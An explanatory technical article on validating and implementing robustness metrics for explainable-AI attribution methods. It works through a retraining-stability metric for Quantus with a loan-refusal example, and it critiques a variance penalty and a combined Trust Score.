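*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (June 2026) tests the validity of seven metrics by comparing them with clinical evidence. It applies the metrics to eight attribution methods, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. The clinical evidence consists of statistical maps of differences in brain tissue, associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgments. Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with this evidence. Metrics also often varied with the type of network rather than with the quality of the explanation.

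Only one metric, called Robustness, did well throughout. It measures how stable explanations are after retraining the same kind of network from a different random starting point, whereas the metrics Quantus lists under robustness measure stability when the input changes. The result therefore supports a kind of test that the large toolkits lack, and gives no support to Local Lipschitz, Max-Sensitivity or the relative metrics.

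This score could plausibly track clinical evidence because networks that start from different random weights may learn different accidental patterns, while a real sign of disease is available to all of them. An explanation that recurs across networks is then more likely to point to the disease. This argument fails if an accidental pattern is also available to every network. For example, if one hospital scanned most of the patients with Alzheimer's and its scanner left a faint mark at the edge of each image, every retrained network could learn the mark. A faithful explanation method would then highlight the mark each time and get a high Robustness score, even though the mark has no clinical relevance.

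Agreement with anatomy also differs from faithfulness. If one network relied on the scanner mark while the others used brain tissue, an accurate explanation of that network would conflict with the radiologists' judgment and with the other networks' explanations. Both comparisons would count against the explanation, even though it revealed a fault that the hospital needed to know about.

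## How to add a robustness metric to a toolkit

Adding a test of retraining stability to a library such as Quantus takes little code, but deciding what the score should mean is harder.

### A design procedure

A contributor can work through eight steps:

1. Name what changes, such as the input, the model or the random seed.
2. Name what must stay fixed, and decide what to do when it doesn't.
3. Choose how to measure the difference between two explanations.
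4. Choose between the average case and the worst case.
5. Calculate the score that random explanations would get.
6. Add controls, which are test cases with a known correct score.
7. Validate the metric on real models and data.
8. Document the settings, the assumptions and the conclusions that a score does not support.

The first two steps come before any programming because they determine what the software has to supply. For example, a metric that requires the prediction to stay the same needs access to the model's predictions.

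### Retraining stability as an example

Suppose a bank's model uses ten features, a to j, and the bank's refusal letters name the three most important ones. The bank wants to know whether the letters would give the same reasons if it retrained the model.

#### What changes and what stays fixed

Retraining can involve a new random seed, new data or a new type of model, and a score that mixes these changes is hard to interpret. This example changes only the seed and keeps the training data, the network's design and the explanation method's settings fixed, including any baseline or background sample. Each retrained model must come within a stated margin of the best model's accuracy.

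The decision has to stay fixed too, so the metric compares two models only if they predict the same class, with probabilities no more than δ apart. If δ is 0.05, it compares refusals with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.93, but not 0.51 and 0.99. This rule can leave mostly easy cases, so the metric should also report the share of pairs it keeps.

#### Comparing the explanations

The applicant sees three reasons without scores, so a suitable measure is the fraction of the top three features that two explanations share. Suppose the bank trains three models that all refuse the applicant with similar probabilities. The top three features in their explanations are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, e}.

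| Pair of models | Features in common | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a, b | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | a, c | 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | a | 1/3 |

The mean overlap is 5/9, or about 0.56. The worst case is 1/3, but this minimum can only stay the same or fall as the bank trains more models, so unlike the mean, it is not comparable between studies that use different numbers of models. If the bank cares only about the model it now uses, say model 1, it should average the overlaps for the two pairs that include that model, which gives 2/3.

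#### Correcting for chance

Random sets overlap as well. Each feature in one random set of three has a 3 in 10 chance of appearing in another, so the expected overlap is 0.30. With only four features it would be 0.75. A correction puts both cases on the same scale:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.556 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.37

The corrected score is 1 for identical sets, 0 for chance overlap and negative for anything less. Three random sets of three features have a mean overlap of 5/9 or more about 8% of the time, so a score of 0.37 for one applicant is weak evidence that the models agree at all, and the metric needs to be computed over many applicants.

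In the pseudocode below, k is the number of reasons in the letter and d is the number of features.

```
for each applicant x:
    for each model m:
        p[m]   = predicted probability of refusal
        top[m] = the k features with the largest absolute scores
    overlaps = empty list
    for each pair of models m and n:
        if m and n predict the same class and |p[m] - p[n]| <= delta:
            add (number of features in both top[m] and top[n]) / k to overlaps
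    if overlaps is empty:
        score[x] = not a number
    else:
        score[x] = (mean of overlaps - k/d) / (1 - k/d)
report the mean of the valid scores and the share of pairs compared
```

If the letter also states whether each feature counted for or against the applicant, a match should require the same sign. The agreement expected by chance then falls to 0.15 if both signs are equally likely.

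#### Why the score needs a faithfulness metric beside it

An explanation method that returned {a, b, c} for every model would get a perfect score, but that score wouldn't show whether the explanations were faithful. Suppose the three models are a + b + c, a + b + d and a + c + e, and every feature equals 1 for this applicant, so each model outputs 3. A simple faithfulness test sets the named features to zero and measures how much of the output disappears, averaged over the three models.

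| Explanation | Retraining stability | Share of output removed |
|---|---|---|
| The features each model uses | 0.37 | 100% |
| Always {a, b, c} | 1 | 78% |
| Always {h, i, j} | 1 | 0% |

The faithfulness test immediately exposes {h, i, j}. It also ranks {a, b, c} below the correct explanation, but only if the two scores stay separate. Their average is 0.89 for {a, b, c} and 0.68 for the correct explanation, so a combined score would rank {a, b, c} higher.

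The tester can also use a stricter chance level. This replaces the random sets with a comparison between one model's explanation of an applicant and another model's explanation of a different applicant. An explanation that never changes always matches itself, so chance becomes 1 and the corrected score is 0/0, which is undefined. But a linear model's gradient is also the same for every applicant, and in that case the constant explanation is correct. An undefined score therefore can't replace the faithfulness result, but it is a reason to check it.

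#### Controls and validation

Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend that users include a random explanation to check that a metric behaves well in their own setting. A contributor adding a retraining-stability metric can calculate the correct scores for several controls in advance. The handmade models for these controls are linear, with chosen weights, an approach similar to that of XAI-Units.

| Control | Correct score |
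|---|---|
| One model compared with itself, using plain gradients | 1 |
| Handmade models that share two of their top three features | 0.52 |
| Handmade models that share one | 0.05 |
| Handmade models that share none | −0.43 |
| Random explanations | 0 on average |

Sampling methods such as LIME also need repeated runs on the same model as a control, to distinguish sampling error from any effect of retraining.

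These controls test the arithmetic. To test whether the metric responds to what it is meant to measure, the contributor could add a near-copy of an important column to a real dataset and retrain. Models from different training runs can then rely on different copies, so stability should fall. If it doesn't, either the models rely on both copies or the metric is too coarse to detect the difference, and inspecting the models would show which.

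An explanation that switches between correlated features in this way can be faithful to both models, as the Quantus guidelines also note. The metric's documentation should therefore state that a low score alone does not count against the explanation method.

The contributor should also check whether the metric still ranks explanation methods in the same order with new seeds, another value of δ, or five reasons instead of three. MetaQuantus could add evidence that the metric is reliable.

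### Fitting the metric into Quantus

According to the Quantus contributor guide, a contributor first chooses one of the library's six categories, then puts the metric's file in that category's folder and lists it in the folder's index file. Retraining stability fits best under robustness. The randomisation metrics also involve changes to the model, but they give explanations higher scores for changing.

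Each metric is a class that inherits from a base class named Metric. The base class prepares the data, obtains explanations and collects the scores, so a new class mainly has to supply the score calculation.

The Quantus guide to adding metrics is out of date, so copying a recent metric is safer than following it. In the guide, robustness metrics inherit from a separate parent class, PerturbationMetric, and score one input at a time with a function called `evaluate_instance`. In the current documentation, Avg-Sensitivity inherits directly from Metric and scores a whole batch with `evaluate_batch`. The guide also suggests a class called BatchedMetric for speed, but this is now just another name for Metric, and the developers plan to remove it in the next major release.

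#### Supplying more than one model

Measuring retraining stability requires at least two models, but a standard metric call accepts only one, as does `quantus.evaluate`, the Quantus function that runs several metrics on several explanation methods.

A user creates a metric before calling it, so the smallest change is to supply the retrained models at that point:

```
class RetrainingStability, inheriting from Metric:
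    name                = "Retraining stability"
    score_direction     = higher is better
    evaluation_category = robustness
    data_applicability  = tabular

    create(other_models, k, delta):
        store the models and settings

    evaluate_batch(model, x_batch, y_batch, a_batch):
        for each m in model and other_models:
            predictions[m]  = m.predict(x_batch)
            explanations[m] = explain_batch(m, x_batch, y_batch)
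        return one corrected score per input
```

This works because the base class's helper function, `explain_batch`, can explain any model passed to it. The normal call and `quantus.evaluate` could stay as they are. The user would have to supply an explanation function, since precomputed attributions for one model are not enough.

Storing the models among the metric's settings breaks a convention. According to Quantus' *Getting Started*, settings that affect the metric itself should be passed when the metric is created, while models, data and explanations should be passed when it is called. Someone reading another person's code could easily overlook models stored among the settings. Adding a list of models to the call would be clearer, but it would require changing `quantus.evaluate` and the base class that every metric shares.

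A larger redesign would separate scoring from training. quanda is a related library that evaluates methods for tracing predictions back to training examples. Its Metric objects calculate scores, and its Benchmark objects manage the whole evaluation. A Benchmark contains a metric, a model and a training dataset, and can also contain a Trainer. In Quantus, a similar object could retrain the bank's model ten times and pass the results to the metric.

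A contributor could borrow an interface from other libraries. One function in BEExAI takes both the model to explain and a random reference model. attribench's Max-Sensitivity metric takes a "model factory", a function that produces a model on request, which could be adapted to produce a differently trained model each time. Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric* clones the model it receives and randomises the clone. This avoids a second input, but cloning can't produce an equally accurate alternative model.

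For a first version, the best choice is to store the models when creating the metric, because this leaves every existing metric unchanged. The benchmark design becomes worthwhile if Quantus is meant to do the retraining itself.

#### Tests, warnings and missing scores

Quantus' developers aim for tests that cover nearly all of the code. The example with ten features makes a good test because the metric should return 0.37, to two decimal places, for its three handmade linear models. When a user creates a metric, it normally prints a warning with its name, sensitive settings and a citation of the source paper. For retraining stability, the sensitive settings are k, δ, the number of models and what varied between training runs. The guide also calls for a written description that includes the metric's assumptions.

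The example in *Getting Started* averages results with NumPy's `mean` function, which returns "not a number" if any score is missing. A single applicant on whom all the models disagree would therefore make the average unusable. The contributor should use a version of `mean` that skips missing values, and print how many it skipped.

### OpenXAI and LATEC as hosts

OpenXAI would suit the bank's example well. Its data are tabular, and it already includes random explanations as a baseline. Its neural networks have only 100 units in each hidden layer, so retraining them takes little computation. Its Feature Agreement metric could do most of the calculation, with another model's explanation in place of the known answer.

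The obstacle is again the number of models. A custom metric for OpenXAI is a function that takes inputs, predictions, explanations and one model object, and returns a number. The contributor submits a form with a link to the code. Agarwal and colleagues provide two trained models per dataset, a logistic regression and a neural network, so comparing them would test the effect of changing the model type. To test the effect of retraining, a contributor would need to add retrained copies of the network. Copies of the logistic regression would be less useful, because training it to completion on the same data normally gives the same coefficients whatever the seed.

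LATEC would suit images and three-dimensional scans. Klein and colleagues released about 326,000 heatmaps and 378,000 metric scores, so a researcher can test some new metrics without computing explanations. The heatmaps cover several networks per dataset, which is enough to study how explanations differ between networks that give an image the same label. Studying stability under retraining would need new models and new heatmaps.

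A metric added to Quantus would not automatically become available in the LATEC benchmark. LATEC's code, hosted by the German research group IML-DKFZ, uses copies of Captum and Quantus modified for three-dimensional data. A contributor would have to add the metric to the modified copy of Quantus and write a configuration file for it.

| Host | Data | What it lacks for retraining stability |
|---|---|---|
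| Quantus | Images, tables and time series | A way to pass several models to the call |
| OpenXAI | Tables | Retrained copies of its neural networks |
| LATEC | Images, scans and point clouds | Retrained networks and their heatmaps |

Quantus is the best toolkit to add the code to, since it covers the most common kinds of data and many researchers already use it. OpenXAI is the best place for a first public comparison because retraining takes so little compute there.

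### Cross-method variance

Two proposals from 2026 would add new scores to toolkits and benchmarks. Elangovan and Ting, who measured how far chest X-ray heatmaps moved during fine-tuning, want leaderboards to penalise networks whose stability depends on the explanation method. Their formula is

σ²(M) = average of (S_M,a − S̄_M)², over explanation methods a

S_M,a is the stability of network M under method a, and S̄_M is the network's average stability over all the methods. With two methods, the formula reduces to the square of half the difference between their two scores. InceptionV3 scores 0.777 and 0.643, so the formula gives 0.067² = 0.0045.

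| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Variance | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.00002 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.0045 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.0046 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 have almost the same variance, although InceptionV3 is far more stable under both methods. A network that scored 0.10 under both would have a variance of zero, the best possible. Elangovan and Ting also want benchmarks to report the separate scores, which would show the difference. But a penalty based on the variance would still penalize InceptionV3 about as much as ResNet50V2, and wouldn't penalize the network with two scores of 0.10 at all. The lower of the two scores is a better summary for a hospital that hasn't yet chosen an explanation method.

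The variance also depends on how one compares heatmaps. The two networks tie when the formula uses overlaps, but applying it to the correlations that Elangovan and Ting report gives 0.0069 for InceptionV3 and 0.0027 for ResNet50V2.

Heatmaps can also overlap by chance. If two random heatmaps each mark a share p of the image, their overlap (the shared area divided by the total marked area) is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.11 when each marks 20% of the image and 0.67 when each marks 80%. An explanation method that produces broad heatmaps therefore scores higher even if its explanations are no more stable. Part of the variance between methods may come from this difference in breadth, so each score needs its own correction for chance before any comparison.

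Elangovan and Ting say that LATEC would need only minimal extension to report this variance. Calculating it from LATEC's existing robustness scores would be simple, since the scores for each network and method are already public. But those scores lack a common scale across explanation methods, so the variance would partly reflect differences in scale. Repeating the X-ray analysis would also require heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning.

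### The Trust Score

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) combines robustness and fidelity into one number, the Trust Score. The researchers tested it with SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features.

To measure robustness, R, they add random noise to an input ten times and rescale each explanation so that its scores sum to 1. They then average the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of shares, and subtract it from 1. To measure fidelity, F, their term for faithfulness, they replace the top k features with average values and see how the prediction changes, for five values of k from 3 to 82. The Trust Score is

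T = α × R + (1 − α) × F

with α set to 0.5 by default.

The approach tests stability and fidelity on the same inputs and model, and a single number is easy to compare or track over time. The weights also make a user's priorities explicit. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stability when non-technical staff will see the explanations, and more to fidelity when the explanations are for regulators.

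#### What the single number hides

Very different explanations can get nearly the same score. Both rows below use SHAP, one with XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, and the other with a neural network that has extra limits on overfitting.

| Model | Robustness | Fidelity | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| Regularised neural network | 0.748 | 0.866 | 0.807 |

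The neural network leads when α is 0.50, and XGBoost leads when it is 0.52. A ministry choosing between them would be relying on a weight that nobody can set that precisely.

XGBoost's robustness, the highest in the study, has another problem. For some inputs on which the model was almost certain, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so the divergence was undefined. Ralinirina and colleagues fixed this by adding a tiny constant to each feature's score, which turns a list of zeros into 83 equal shares. Two all-zero explanations then count as identical, which raises the robustness score. The failed calculation was a useful warning, but people who read only the final score won't see it.

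#### A reversed fidelity score

The printed formula for fidelity is, leaving out a small constant in the denominator,

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|

Suppose a model predicts 0.90. If replacing the top three features lowers the prediction to 0.30, those features matter, but F₃ is only 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 0.33. If replacing them changes nothing, F₃ is a perfect 1. The formula gives higher scores to explanations that name irrelevant features, although the paper describes a high value as a sign that the top features matter.

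The published results follow the formula. Fidelity mostly falls as Ralinirina and colleagues remove more features, as expected if a larger change lowers the score. For the original neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by only 1.6% on average, while removing SHAP's changed it by 16.1%. LIME nevertheless has the higher Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. Replacing F with 1 − F reverses the order, giving about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

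Under the printed formula, a constant explanation that names only unused features gets full marks for both robustness and F₃, even though the two metrics were paired to catch constant explanations.

Another difficulty is that a fifth of the fidelity score comes from k = 82, where the ranking hardly matters because only one of the 83 features remains. SHAP and LIME differ by at most 0.001 at this level on every model.

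The bank's example shows that a correct fidelity formula would fix the reversal but not the averaging. A toolkit should report robustness and faithfulness in separate columns. If an institution needs a single decision, it can set a minimum for each and reject any explanation method that misses either, so that high robustness can't make up for a lack of faithfulness.

### What to report

#### Software and settings

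On Quantus' PyPI page, the developers advise users to record the release version. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, a copy of the release notes, shows why. Version 0.3.0 changed the default way of rescaling attributions, and version 0.6.0 rewrote five faithfulness metrics to process inputs in batches. The developers compared old and new results over 30 random runs per sample, and statistical tests on the metrics with random components found strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. Some of the remaining disagreements may be false alarms, but a reader can't tell without the version number. Version 0.6.0 made up only 59% of downloads in a recent quarter, according to pepy.tech's *quantus*, so many people still install older versions.

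A report should list a metric's settings rather than say "default settings", because the documented defaults can be inconsistent. In the documentation for Avg-Sensitivity, for example, the code signature specifies uniform noise with a bound of 0.2, but the text below it describes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two kinds of noise are similar in typical size, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Quantus can list a metric's settings through `get_params`, and a researcher can save that list with the results. The report should also include the explanation method's version and settings.

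| Item | For input stability | For retraining stability |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Type and size of the noise, and the scale of the features | Seed, data or design, and how much the models' accuracy varied |
| What stayed fixed | Limit on the change in the prediction | The same limit, and the share of pairs that met it |
| Comparison | Distance, rescaling and treatment of signs | The same, with k and the chance level |
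| Samples | Inputs, and altered copies of each | Inputs, models, and runs per model |
| Companion score | A named faithfulness metric | A named faithfulness metric |

#### Uncertainty

Retraining stability varies with which applicants and which models are used, and using many applicants does not make up for using few models. In the example with ten features, leaving out model 1 lowers the score from 0.37 to 0.05, while leaving out either of the others raises it to 0.52. A researcher should therefore resample both the models and the applicants when calculating an interval.

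Ralinirina and colleagues base each 95% interval on ten resamples, which is too few to locate the interval's ends reliably, because only one resample in 40 should fall beyond each end. Using a thousand would take almost no extra computation, because resampling reuses scores that the researcher has already computed.

#### Cost

The report should give the number of explanations, the time per explanation, the hardware and any training time. These figures can change which metric seems practical to run. With ten models and 300 applicants, retraining stability needs 3,000 explanations. Max-Sensitivity with Quantus' default of 200 altered copies needs 60,300 for the same applicants. At ten seconds per explanation, roughly the speed of KernelSHAP in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, retraining stability takes about eight hours and Max-Sensitivity about seven days. Retraining stability also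 requires training the ten models, which takes little time for a small network on loan data but could take longer than the explanations for a big image model.
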